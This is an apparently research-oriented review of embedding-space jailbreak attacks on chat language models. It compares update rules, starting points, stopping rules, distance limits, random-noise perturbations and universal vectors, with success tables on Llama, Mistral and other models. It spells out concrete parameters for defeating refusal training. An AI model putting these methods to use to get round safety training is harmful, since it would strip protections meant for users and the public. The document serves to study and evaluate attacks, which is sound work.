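*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) explains that GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, which it then has to test with forward passes. Replacing a token changes its embedding so much that the gradient at the original token is a poor predictor of the loss after the swap. Several swaps made together could also undo each other's benefits. In an embedding attack, each vector moves so little that it barely changes the best direction for the others.

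In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues called their simultaneous update naive because it ignores the order in which a language model processes text. The model's calculations at each position depend on the vectors before it, but the update moves each later vector using a gradient computed before the earlier ones moved. With short steps, the earlier vectors change little, and the next iteration computes a new gradient from the updated vectors. In their experiments, the attack still triggered the target.

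### No limit on the change

Attacks on image classifiers usually include a projection. After each step, the attacker moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the edge of a permitted range, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. Schwinn and colleagues omit the projection and let the vectors take any value, because nobody has to look at them and the aim is to find the worst output the model can produce. They note in their 2023 paper that the resulting vectors lie outside the range of inputs the model saw in training.

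In practice, the step size and the number of iterations still limit how far the attack can move the vectors. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) describes the step size of a signed update as the radius of a region around the current point, because no coordinate can leave that region in one step. After 200 steps of 0.001, no coordinate can have moved by more than 0.2, and any that changed direction will have moved less. Running the attack for longer therefore gives it more time to lower the loss and also lets the vectors move further from where they began.

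### Where to start and when to stop

The rule needs starting vectors. Schwinn and colleagues found in their preprint that the choice had little effect on the results, and they always started from the embedding vectors of a string of identical characters. This start often produces repeated characters in the output, but the preprint's check for refusal phrases would not catch them. The starting point can therefore affect the quality of an answer without changing the measured success rate.

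*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the starting point and the number of iterations together. The attack targeted a Llama model with 7 billion weights and optimized the entire input, which did not include the request. Some inputs started as randomly chosen real tokens, some as random vectors, and some as half of each. A response counted as a success only if it began with the target, contained no refusal phrase, and did not mostly repeat tokens after the target. The table gives the success rate at three points in the attack.

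| Vectors in the input | Starting point | 100 iterations | 500 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real token | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Random vector | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 | Real tokens | 77% | 53% | 58% |
| 40 | Random vectors | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 40 | Half of each | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 100 | Real tokens | 67% | 42% | 27% |
| 100 | Random vectors | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| 100 | Half of each | 65% | 40% | 30% |

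The kind of starting point made little consistent difference, which agrees with the preprint. But when Xu and colleagues drew the random vectors from a standard normal distribution, the model often produced nonsense, so they instead drew them around the average of the model's real embedding vectors, with a matching spread.

The number of iterations had a much larger effect. With 100 randomly initialized vectors, three-quarters of the successes at iteration 100 had disappeared by iteration 1,000. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the vectors keep making the target more likely while the text after it becomes repetitive. A single vector has less freedom to overfit, and it continued to improve until at least iteration 500. Xu and colleagues used a step size nine times as large as Schwinn and colleagues did, so the iteration counts are not directly comparable. Each number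 in a vector could move by up to 0.9 in 100 of the larger steps, compared with 0.2 in 200 of the smaller ones.

If long runs can spoil the answer, the attacker has to decide when to stop. One option is to stop as soon as the model writes the target, which took about nine iterations on average in the 2024 experiments. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues achieved a 68.5% success rate this way on Llama 2 with twenty attacked vectors. They also ran the attack for 200 iterations, generated an answer at every tenth one, and counted a request as a success if any of its answers succeeded. This raised the rate to 100% on Llama 2, but only from 98.1% to 99.4% on Mistral 7B. The first vectors that trigger the target are evidently not always good enough to bring out the rest of the answer, at least on Llama 2. But the longer run also gives each request about twenty chances, which would raise the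 rate even if the vectors did not improve.

Taking only the last set of vectors is a poor choice too. The preprint reports that universal attacks were less successful at the final iteration than at earlier ones in every setting that tested them on new requests. The loss is thus an unreliable stopping signal, and generating text at intervals and judging the answers is safer. The answers need to be long enough to show whether anything useful follows a compliant opening. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* therefore does not stop its attack when a short preview looks successful.

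### Adam, clipping and distance penalties

That method, from 2026, also replaces the signed rule with three components. The first is Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and moves each number in proportion to

$$-\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient entry stays at 0.01, then $m$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{v}$ is also 0.01, so the number moves by a full step, just as under the signed rule. If the entry alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, $m$ is close to zero but $\sqrt{v}$ is still 0.01, and the number hardly moves. Adam therefore damps the back-and-forth jumps that a constant signed step can cause. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which searches over weighted mixtures of tokens, gives its purpose in adding Adam as better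 convergence and a more robust optimization.

Adam is closely related to the signed rule, and becomes identical to it when it has no memory of earlier gradients and $\varepsilon$ is zero. To test how much Adam's individual adjustments matter, Balles and colleagues trained small image classifiers with two altered versions of it. One shuffled the damping factors at random among the coordinates, and the other replaced them with their average. Both performed about as well as the original, which suggests that Adam gets most of its effect from the sign. If that also holds for attacking inputs, switching from the signed rule to Adam would be a refinement, but the experiment only covered training weights.

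The second component is gradient clipping. If the total length of the gradient exceeds a limit, the attack scales the whole gradient down to that limit, keeping its direction. Clipping would have no effect under the signed rule, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. But Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and one exceptionally large gradient would distort them for many iterations. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes clipping as acting on gradients straight from the backward pass, and so before they enter the averages.

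The third is a penalty on distance, which the attack adds to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(E) + \lambda\,\lVert E - E^{(0)} \rVert_2^2$$

$E$ holds the current vectors, $E^{(0)}$ holds the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the originals. The penalty's gradient is $2\lambda(E - E^{(0)})$, so the pull back towards the originals grows with the distance. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* needs a penalty like this because it changes the vectors of the request's own words, and a large change could make the model answer a different question. Schwinn and colleagues mostly leave the request's vectors unchanged and change separate vectors after them, so they need a penalty less.

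The penalty also affects where the method starts. Each new attempt at a failed request starts from the original vectors instead of the failed ones. The paper gives several reasons. The failed vectors are already known not to work, and a fresh start may lead to a different region. An attack that continued from them would start with a nonzero penalty and might use its first iterations to undo earlier changes. Restarting also keeps the vectors from drifting further from the originals with each attempt.

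Xu and colleagues use a hard limit instead of a penalty. After each signed step, they clip any value that is too many standard deviations from that coordinate's average across the vocabulary. With forty vectors that started as half tokens and half random vectors, this raised the success rate at iteration 1,000 from 62% to 83%. The same limit reduced the rate for a single vector from 88% to 8%, because one vector has to move further to produce the target by itself. A looser limit raised the single-vector rate to 95%.

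None of this shows which optimizer is best. On all four models tested, the 2026 method was more successful than an attack with appended vectors, but it also changed different vectors, used longer targets and made up to four attempts at each request. Nobody has yet reported success rates for different update rules with everything else held fixed.

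## Which vectors are changed and how far they move

An attacker can append new vectors to the request, change the request's own vectors, or discard the request and optimize a whole input from scratch. Each method conveys what the user wants to the model differently, so moving the vectors can cause different problems in each case.

### Where the model finds the request

Schwinn and colleagues append a few new vectors to the request and leave its own vectors as the lookup produced them. In the preprint, they say they avoided attacking the request's own vectors because the attack might overfit and reduce the quality of the text. Appending preserves the request's wording, but the model combines information from all earlier positions when it starts its answer, so an appended vector can still change what the model does with the words before it.

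The in-place attack in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, by Li, Fung and colleagues, moves every vector in the formatted prompt, including those for the control tokens that mark the user's turn. The kitten request alone has 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 adjustable numbers, compared with 20,480 for five appended vectors. If the vectors for "grey kitten" move too far, the model might answer a different request, such as one for a boat's name.

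To see how often answers went wrong, Li and colleagues sorted 3,360 responses from four models. Two judge models both rated 63.6% as harmful answers and disagreed about another 13.9%. Refusals made up 3.4%. The remaining 19.0% contained no standard refusal phrase, but both judges rated them safe. These include the baking ingredients and the screenplay mentioned earlier, endless repetition, headings with nothing under them, and refusals in other languages.

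Li and colleagues conclude that about four-fifths of the responses stayed with the original request. That figure counts every response the judges disagreed about as on topic, so 63.6% is a safer minimum. With appended vectors, 32.7% of responses contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by both judges. Changing the request in place therefore did not produce more empty or irrelevant answers than appending vectors to it, contrary to the preprint's concern. However, the in-place attack also used longer targets and retried failed requests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement.

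In *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues leave the request out of the input, so the topic reaches the model only through the target, which restates it. For the kitten request, the target might be "Sure, here is a name for a grey kitten". Once the vectors have made the model write this sentence, the model continues from it. The target must therefore be specific, because "Sure, here is" alone would give the model no information about what to supply.

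An input optimized from scratch also contains no ordinary text to keep it close to what the model saw in training, which may explain why these attacks overfit badly in long runs.

### Three ways to limit the movement

The squared-distance penalty in the in-place attack is weak. With Li and colleagues' weight, moving twenty vectors by a distance of 1 each would add 0.002 to the loss, which starts at 9.95 in the kitten example. Short steps and a limit of 100 iterations per attempt probably do more than the penalty to keep the vectors near their starting points.

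Clipping instead confines every vector to the same box around the vocabulary's average, so it doesn't favor the meaning of any particular word. The box is large. If the limit is five standard deviations, a vector in one of the corners is five times as far from the average as a typical token vector. Even so, this limit doubled the success rate of the 100-vector attack at iteration 1,000, from 30% to 60%. With forty vectors, a limit of ten standard deviations gave 62%, the same as no limit. Clipping can thus prevent some overfitting, but only if the box is small enough to constrain the optimization.

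A third option is a hard limit on how far each vector may travel from its own starting point. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes this version, which developers use when they train models against embedding attacks. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the vector of token $i$, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p\,(y \mid E(x) + \delta) \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

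where $E(x)$ holds the request's original vectors, $y$ is the target and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted distance. After each step, the attack shrinks any change longer than $\epsilon$ back to that length. Unlike a penalty, this limit holds however strongly the loss pulls the other way. A researcher can also vary $\epsilon$ and ask how large a change a model withstands.

### Turning vectors back into text

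Someone who wants to read an optimized input has to convert its vectors into tokens. The usual method is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding vector is most similar. Li and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$x_i^{*} = \arg\max_{v}\; \frac{e_i^{*} \cdot w_v}{\lVert e_i^{*} \rVert\, \lVert w_v \rVert}$$

Here $e_i^{*}$ is the optimized vector at position $i$, $w_v$ is the embedding vector of token $v$, and $x_i^{*}$ is the token that the projection returns. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Because the formula divides by the vectors' lengths, only their directions affect the result.

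On all four models, the projection returned the original request, with no token changed. A person who inspected the projected text would see an ordinary request and no sign of an attack. The projection removed the changes that made the attack work, so an attacker who pasted the text into a chat window would be submitting the original request, which the model already refuses. A host that accepts vectors could still detect the attack by checking whether each vector exactly matches a row of the embedding matrix, because the altered vectors would not.

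The vectors can change quite a lot and still round to the original text. Suppose that two token vectors have the same length and are at right angles. The boundary between them is at 45 degrees, so a vector that starts at one token would have to move at least 71% of its own length, straight towards the other, before its projection changed. If the tokens were only 60 degrees apart, the shortest such move would still be 50%. Movement in most other directions is even less likely to change the text, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given token vector, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Li and colleagues report no distances or angles that would show how large the changes were.

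When the attack appends vectors, there is no request to recover, and rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens breaks the attack. In the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues report that converting their optimized vectors this way did not give an effective text jailbreak. Other continuous searches can produce vectors that still work after rounding. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) adds a regularization term to the optimization, and the resulting tokens could still jailbreak models. As *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes it, a method called PEZ rounds to real tokens before every forward pass, so it always measures the loss on an input that somebody could type. Both methods account for rounding during the search, whereas an unrestricted attack never needs to convert its vectors to tokens.

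### How far nine steps can reach

In the NeurIPS version, individual attacks triggered the affirmative response after nine signed steps of 0.001 on average, which can move no coordinate by more than 0.009. For a vector of $D$ coordinates after $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the straight-line distance from the start satisfies

$$\lVert e^{T} - e^{0} \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{D}\; T\alpha \;=\; 64 \times 9 \times 0.001 \;=\; 0.576$$

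when $D$ is 4,096. A vector reaches this limit only if every coordinate moves in the same direction at all nine steps. If the directions were random, a typical coordinate would end up three steps from its start, since random steps add up with the square root of their number, and the vector would have moved by about 0.19.

Whether 0.576 is a large distance depends on how long token vectors are. Few measurements have been published, but the random-noise study by Dubey and colleagues allows a rough estimate. It reports how much noise they added and the ratio of the noise's length to that of the prompt's own vectors. Dividing the first by the second gives an average token vector length of about 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 for Mistral 7B. The table uses these lengths.

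| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Implied length of an average token vector | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Implied size of a typical coordinate | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Upper limit for nine steps, as a multiple of the length | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Distance if step directions were random, as a multiple of the length | 0.4 | 1.4 |

These figures are estimates. The study's average includes padding, the filler tokens that bring a prompt up to a fixed length, so if padding vectors are shorter than ordinary ones, real token vectors are longer than the table suggests. The starting vectors in an appended attack may also differ from the average length. Even so, the estimates show that a step of 0.001 is not necessarily small, since it is about an eighth of a typical coordinate in the Llama model and about half of one in the Mistral model. Nine such steps could move a vector further than its own length, so a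 low step count is poor evidence that the input has hardly changed.

The scale differs even more in other models. For Gemma 2 9B, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found that the same coordinate differs by more than 0.025 between different tokens' vectors in 99% of cases. That gap is several times the size of a typical coordinate in either model in the table. A change of 0.009 would be modest in Gemma but drastic in Mistral, so readers can't judge a distance unless the researcher also reports the length of the vectors.

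The same paper contains the most direct observation of how attacked vectors end up. Easley and Farquhar ran embedding attacks that could change the request's own vectors without limit. In successful attacks, the vectors' lengths barely changed, and the cosine between the old and new vectors was very close to 1. They therefore did not weaken the attacker by restricting distance or angle, since almost any such limit would have allowed either every attack or none.

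They report only that the cosine is "very close to 1", which is consistent with a range of distances. Two vectors of equal length $L$ with cosine $c$ are $L\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. At a cosine of 0.99 the distance is 14% of the length, and at 0.999 it is 4%. Both are far below the 71% needed to turn one token into an unrelated one. The finding fits the in-place attack by Li and colleagues, where rounding never changed the text. It need not apply to appended vectors, which have no meaning to preserve and can move without damaging the request.

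### When larger changes hurt the answer

An attack with no limit on distance can move the embeddings so far that the output gets worse. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues plotted the size of the change against output quality for the Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. Larger changes were associated with fewer correct answers and higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting.

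The plot covers changes of up to about 2. Over the 100 iterations of each attack, a vector would move 6.4, the upper limit, if every step went in the same direction, and about 0.64 if the steps were random. The vectors apparently moved in a fairly consistent direction, but not in a straight line.

However, the damage may come from longer optimization rather than distance, since vectors that have moved further have usually been fitted to the target for more iterations. The plot cannot separate these two effects, but comparing attacks that reached the same loss at different distances from the start could help do so.

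The result also comes from an unusual model, which answered only 3.6% of the Harry Potter questions correctly without an attack. The same study found no loss of fluency in ordinary safety-trained models. Responses had lower perplexity under attack than without it for all the models tested, most clearly for Mistral 7B. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluent text, since a phrase repeated many times is also highly predictable. But these models show no sign that appending an attack generally makes the answer incoherent.

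### Random noise in place of a gradient

If a model stops refusing once the vectors have moved a certain distance, an attacker might not need to know which way to move them. Dubey and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by adding an independent random number to every coordinate of every vector in the full prompt, including the chat template and an empty system message. They drew all the numbers from the same normal distribution, with mean zero. They left the vectors for the model's own answer unchanged.

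The study covered six chat models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The researchers ran each request 20 times with fresh noise each time, and kept trying new noise if none of these runs produced an unsafe answer. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled every output as safe, unsafe or degenerate, and the researchers read every output it labeled unsafe. A request counted as jailbroken if any of its runs gave an unsafe answer. For comparison, they also ran each request 20 times without noise. These runs could still differ because the software sampled tokens at random.

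Every request eventually got an unsafe answer from every model.

| Model | Requests answered without noise (20 runs) | Requests answered with noise (20 runs) | Average noisy runs needed | Most noisy runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 | 14 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 | 8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 | 15 |
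| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 | 12 |

Without noise, the models answered 48% of the requests on average, so noise accounts for only about half of the headline result of 100%. SmolLM3 and Mistral 7B answered nearly everything when asked directly, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether noise defeats refusals. The evidence comes from the other four models, mainly Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini. These three together answered about 12% of requests without noise and 98% within 20 noisy runs.

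Allowing more than 20 draws raised the average success rate from 98.8% to 100%, but explains little else about the result. Repeated sampling can give even a weak attack a perfect score: if each draw independently has a 3% chance of success, 20 draws succeed at least once 46% of the time and 160 draws do so 99% of the time. For five of the six models, however, the first unsafe answer took fewer than two draws on average, and the runs without noise also had 20 tries. Only Qwen2.5 needed more than 20 draws, for seven of its requests. The extra draws make the comparison with other attacks slightly unfair, since those, including a gradient-based soft prompt that averaged 81%, stopped at 20 runs. Dubey and colleagues say that further runs did not help the other attacks, which make the same change every time.

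They also chose how much noise to use for each model by trying several levels on a small sample of unsafe requests and keeping the one that gave the most unsafe answers. If that sample came from the same 100 requests, the choice was partly fitted to the test. But they chose only one number per model, so this is unlikely to explain a jump from 8% to 100%.

A more serious concern is that an answer could be labeled "unsafe" even if it supplied only part of the requested material or repeated harmful text in a loop. In one example, the same request with the same amount of noise gave an unsafe answer in one run, a reply in another language in a second and degenerate text in a third. Degenerate outputs, which included nonsense, loops and replies on unrelated topics, became more common as the noise increased. They did not count as successes, so they do not inflate the 100% figure, but someone using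 the method would have to sort through them. The requests also vary in seriousness. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which only noise got an unsafe answer from a particular model, and seven of these asked for medical or investment advice.

### Why the noise has to be so large

For a prompt of $n$ vectors with $D$ coordinates each, noise with standard deviation $s$ has a total length of about $s\sqrt{nD}$. Dubey and colleagues divide this by the length of the prompt's own vectors, taken together:

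$$r \approx \frac{s\sqrt{nD}}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

The ratio of the noise's length to the signal's ranged from 6% to 240%. Both extremes came from the two models that hardly refused anything, so the 6% figure is not evidence that a little noise can overcome refusal training. Among the four models that refused a substantial share of requests, the ratio ranged from 39% to 220%.

A first-order estimate shows why random changes must be larger than optimized ones. If a vector moves a distance $\ell$ straight against the gradient $g$, the loss falls by about $\ell\,\lVert g \rVert$. If it moves the same distance in a random direction, the typical change in the loss is only

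$$\frac{\ell\,\lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{D}}$$

and half of the time the loss goes up. With 4,096 coordinates, the random move is 64 times less effective. For the nine vectors of the kitten request, moved together, the factor is 192. The estimate assumes a straight slope, which cannot hold for changes as large as the vectors themselves, so it explains why small amounts of noise usually fail but not why large amounts succeed.

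Dubey and colleagues call it remarkable that the model can still tell what the request was, and they leave the explanation to future work. Geometry may explain part of it. Noise 2.4 times as long as a token vector leaves a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+2.4^2}$, or about 0.38, between the noisy vector and the original. The cosine with an unrelated token would typically be about 0.01. The original token would therefore still be the nearest by a wide margin, and rounding would probably return the request unchanged. This estimate assumes that unrelated token vectors point in more or less random directions, which is only roughly true of a trained model. It also uses the ratio for the whole padded prompt, which could differ from the ratio for individual words.

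The topic of a request can survive heavy noise even when the refusal doesn't. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, suggest that this is because some directions in the embedding space carry the signal that triggers a refusal, while others carry the rest of the meaning. Their evidence comes from a simpler change that also uses no gradient. On ten JailbreakBench requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, they picked one coordinate at random and added the same amount to it in every token's vector, then increased the amount in small steps, in both the positive and the negative direction.

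The model kept refusing when the shift was small. Medium shifts produced harmful answers and answers that partly missed the point of the question, in no clear order. Larger shifts produced text on unrelated subjects and eventually gibberish. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with nine other coordinates and found the same three ranges each time, though with different boundaries. This similarity makes it less likely that refusal depends on a few special coordinates. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that refusal training covers only the vectors of real tokens, and moving the input away from them weakens refusal sooner than it weakens the model's ability to follow the topic. The test used only ten requests to one model, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

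Dubey and colleagues similarly found that, on newer models, the share of unsafe answers rose to a peak as noise increased, then fell as degenerate outputs became more common. The peak was sharp for three of the models, so an attacker without access to gradients still has to find the right amount of noise for each model by trial and error.

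## One request, many requests and other models

An attacker can optimize a separate set of vectors for each request, or look for one set that works on many. Let $x_i$ be request number $i$, $y_i$ its target and $F$ the frozen model. Schwinn and colleagues define the individual and universal attacks as

$$\text{individual: } \min_{e_i}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i \,\|\, e_i),\, y_i\big) \qquad\qquad \text{universal: } \min_{e}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i \,\|\, e),\, y_i\big)$$

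An individual attack optimizes separate vectors $e_i$ for each request. A universal attack optimizes a single $e$ to lower the average loss over $N$ requests, each with its own target.

A universal attack uses the average of the gradients for the individual requests. Suppose that, for one number in the vectors, three requests give gradient entries of 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01. An individual attack on the second request would raise the number, but a universal attack lowers it because the average is about 0.003. If all three entries were 0.01, the universal attack would change the number in the same way as each individual attack. The update therefore favors changes that help with most requests, such as making "Sure" more likely as the first word. The signed rule weakens this effect because it moves a number by a full step even when the entries almost cancel.

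An individual attack suits someone with a fixed list of requests, or a tester who wants to know whether a model contains particular knowledge. Its vectors are optimized for only one request, so it comes closest to the worst case. In the NeurIPS version, it eventually succeeded on every request.

With a universal attack, the attacker optimizes once and appends the same vectors to any new request, without computing another gradient. They can also give the vectors to someone who could not have found them. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers take only about 41 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Testers can use the attack's success on new requests to study how refusal works. If a few vectors stop a model from refusing requests on subjects outside the training set, the model probably has one refusal mechanism for many subjects rather than a separate one for each.

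### Requests outside the training set

In the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues trained universal vectors on the first half of HarmBench's standard behaviors and tested them on the second half. The vectors succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests to Llama 2 7B. They also succeeded on 97.5% of those to Mistral 7B and 96.25% of those to Llama 3 8B, in versions that other researchers had hardened with circuit breaking. Almost every attack had failed when the developers of circuit breaking tested the hardened models.

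Schwinn and colleagues ran the attacks on the hardened models for longer than those on Llama 2 and started them from different vectors, so the higher figures don't mean that the hardened models are easier to attack. The test half contained at most 100 requests, so the difference between the two hardened models is about one request.

A comparison with random vectors would help show how much of this success comes from training the vectors. It is necessary because the random noise that Dubey and colleagues added to prompts also worked on every request without being fitted to any. Their result can't explain the HarmBench figures, though, because they changed the request's own vectors and sometimes needed several random draws.

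Neither version of the study reports the other comparison, which would use the target without the vectors. Both describe generating 100 tokens after the request, the attacked vectors and the target. If this means the target was part of the input, every new request came with a compliant opening already in place. Prefilling alone worked in 42.1% of Qi and colleagues' five-token tests on Llama 2. That is far below 91.6%, though the requests were different, so the vectors probably account for most of the attack's success.

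### More vectors and longer training

In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues varied the number of vectors and the amount of training data. They used AdvBench and counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The table shows success rates at the final iteration for the two models whose results varied most. The other two models stayed between 95.6% and 98.2% in every setting.

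| Model | Vectors | Trained and tested on all requests | Trained on half, tested on the other half | Trained on a quarter, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 79.4% | 90.8% | 89.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 88.5% | 67.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1 | 85.4% | 93.8% | 83.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5 | 87.1% | 92.7% | 85.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20 | 71.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% |

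On Vicuna, increasing the number of vectors from five to twenty lowered the success rate from 87.1% to 71.2%, even though the attack had trained on the same requests. Twenty vectors can do anything that five can, so the drop is probably due to the overfitting that Schwinn and colleagues suspected in the Harry Potter experiment. This scoring rule would have counted even empty or repetitive text as a success, so the lower rate means that more answers contained refusal phrases.

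Llama 2 with twenty vectors shows overfitting in the more usual sense, a gap between training requests and new ones. The attack succeeded on 95.6% of requests when trained on all of them, but on only 79.6% of new requests when trained on half. With one vector, it succeeded on 79.4% when trained on all the requests and on 90.8% of new ones when trained on half. Overfitting can't explain the one-vector result, because it would not make an attack do better on new requests.

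Schwinn and colleagues think less training data sometimes helped because the attack then takes fewer optimization steps. The clearest case is Llama 2 with five vectors, where training on a quarter of the requests instead of half raised the success rate on new requests from 67.3% to 89.0%.

The larger test set contained all of the smaller one, so the extra requests might simply have been easier. But they made up only a third of the larger set. If the attack had succeeded on all of them and done no better on the rest, the rate would have been

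$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 67.3\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 100\% = 78.2\%$$

The attack must therefore also have done better on the original test requests. But using less data does not reliably improve the attack. Going from half the data to a quarter raised the rate in two of the table's six comparisons and lowered it in four, including a drop from 79.6% to 66.9% for Llama 2 with twenty vectors. These uneven results suggest that the rate at any one iteration is noisy.

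The evidence for stopping early is more consistent. Schwinn and colleagues found that the final vectors did worse than earlier ones in every setting with new requests. When they counted a request as a success if the attack worked at any of twenty checks during the run, the success rate on new requests was at least 97.7% in every setting, including the one where the final vectors reached only 66.9%. The repeated chances explain part of that difference. It would be fairer to set aside a third group of requests, measure success on them at intervals, and keep the vectors that do best.

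The Harry Potter questions give similar results on a much smaller scale. In a variant of the attack that also reads possible answers from the model's intermediate layers, one vector trained on a quarter of the questions recovered 12 of the remaining 42 answers (28.6%). With five or twenty vectors, the attack recovered 7. One vector trained on half of the questions recovered 5 of the other 28 answers. The pattern is consistent with overfitting, but a difference of a few questions would change it.

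### What a split within one benchmark leaves open

Splitting a benchmark into training and test halves shows whether the vectors work on more requests like those in the training half. AdvBench contains some near-duplicates, such as two almost identically worded requests for a blog post promoting illegal drugs. A random split can put one in the training half and the other in the test half, so the vectors are tested on a request almost identical to one used in training. The HarmBench experiment split the list by order instead of at random, but it did not reserve any particular subject or type of task for testing either.

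An average can also hide a subject on which the attack always fails. In the preprint, the universal attacks on Mistral 7B never exceeded a 98.1% success rate, and they failed on the same requests every time. Schwinn and colleagues list twelve of these requests, and eleven concern illegal drugs. Individual attacks did succeed on nearly all of the twelve after repeated tries, so the shared vectors may work poorly on that subject. Keyword scoring could also be responsible, if answers about illegal drugs tend to include a phrase on the refusal list. In either case, the attack would look useless on a test set made up of drug requests, even though the problem would barely show on one with few of them.

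The study's other tests of generalization also each stay within one subject. One used TOFU, a set of questions about invented facts. The researchers taught Llama 2 these facts and then made it unlearn them. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with that of the correct answers. For one unlearning method, the score was 0.26 without an attack. With the attack, it was as high as 0.54 on the questions used to train the vectors and 0.52 on new ones.

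In another test, Schwinn and colleagues trained vectors on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book to make Llama 3 8B follow the first sentence of each pair with the second. On 100 new pairs, the overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Some of that increase could come from character names and common words rather than memorized sentences. From the Harry Potter questions, they conclude only that the attack transfers "within one specific topic".

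A stricter test would leave a whole category of requests out of the training set for the vectors. For instance, if developers had trained a model to refuse all requests about pets, a tester could train the vectors on requests for kitten names and then ask for a fish tank design. Training on one benchmark and testing on another would also help, if the tester first removed overlapping requests.

### The same vectors in another model

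Vectors that work on many requests don't necessarily work on other models. A model whose vectors have 5,120 numbers can't process vectors of 4,096 numbers. Even when two models use vectors of the same length, the seventh number in one has no particular connection to the seventh number in the other, because each model starts training from random weights and develops its own internal coordinates.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show the problem with two simplified networks. The first turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses the same internal vector rotated by a matrix $Q^{-1}$, and its weights include a matching rotation, so the two rotations cancel. Both networks give exactly the same output for every input, and any attack on the input itself works equally well on both.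 But if an attacker adds the same change $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the outputs change by

$$\text{first network: } \; w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } \; w \cdot Q\delta$$

In two dimensions, let $w$ and $\delta$ both be $(1, 0)$. Then the first output rises by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is perpendicular to $w$, so the second output stays the same.

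For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the second network's change is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. When the attacker has chosen the best $\delta$ of a given length for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 4{,}096$, this is 1.2%. The chance that a tenth or more of the effect survives, in either direction, is less than three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. A chat model also isn't a weighted sum, so these figures are only an illustration. They do show that two models can behave identically on all text and still respond differently to the same vectors.

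To test actual chat models, Gupta and colleagues placed 80 free vectors in front of the request and trained them as a universal attack on part of AdvBench. They used eight models, grouped by vector length: two with 2,048 numbers per vector, three with 4,096 and three with 5,120. Each of the two larger groups had a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. A judge model scored the answers to the remaining AdvBench requests from 1 to 5 for how much they helped with the harmful request, and the researchers compared these scores with those of the unattacked model.

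Gupta and colleagues call the transferred vectors "overwhelmingly ineffective". On the other models in the group, the vectors mostly didn't increase harmful output. The paper plots individual results but doesn't give an average transfer rate. Over five runs with different random seeds, the attack's success varied widely even on the model it was trained on, and Gupta and colleagues say that this instability limits their conclusions. A weak attack would fail on other models even if their embedding coordinates matched, but the vectors that worked well on their own model failed on the others too.

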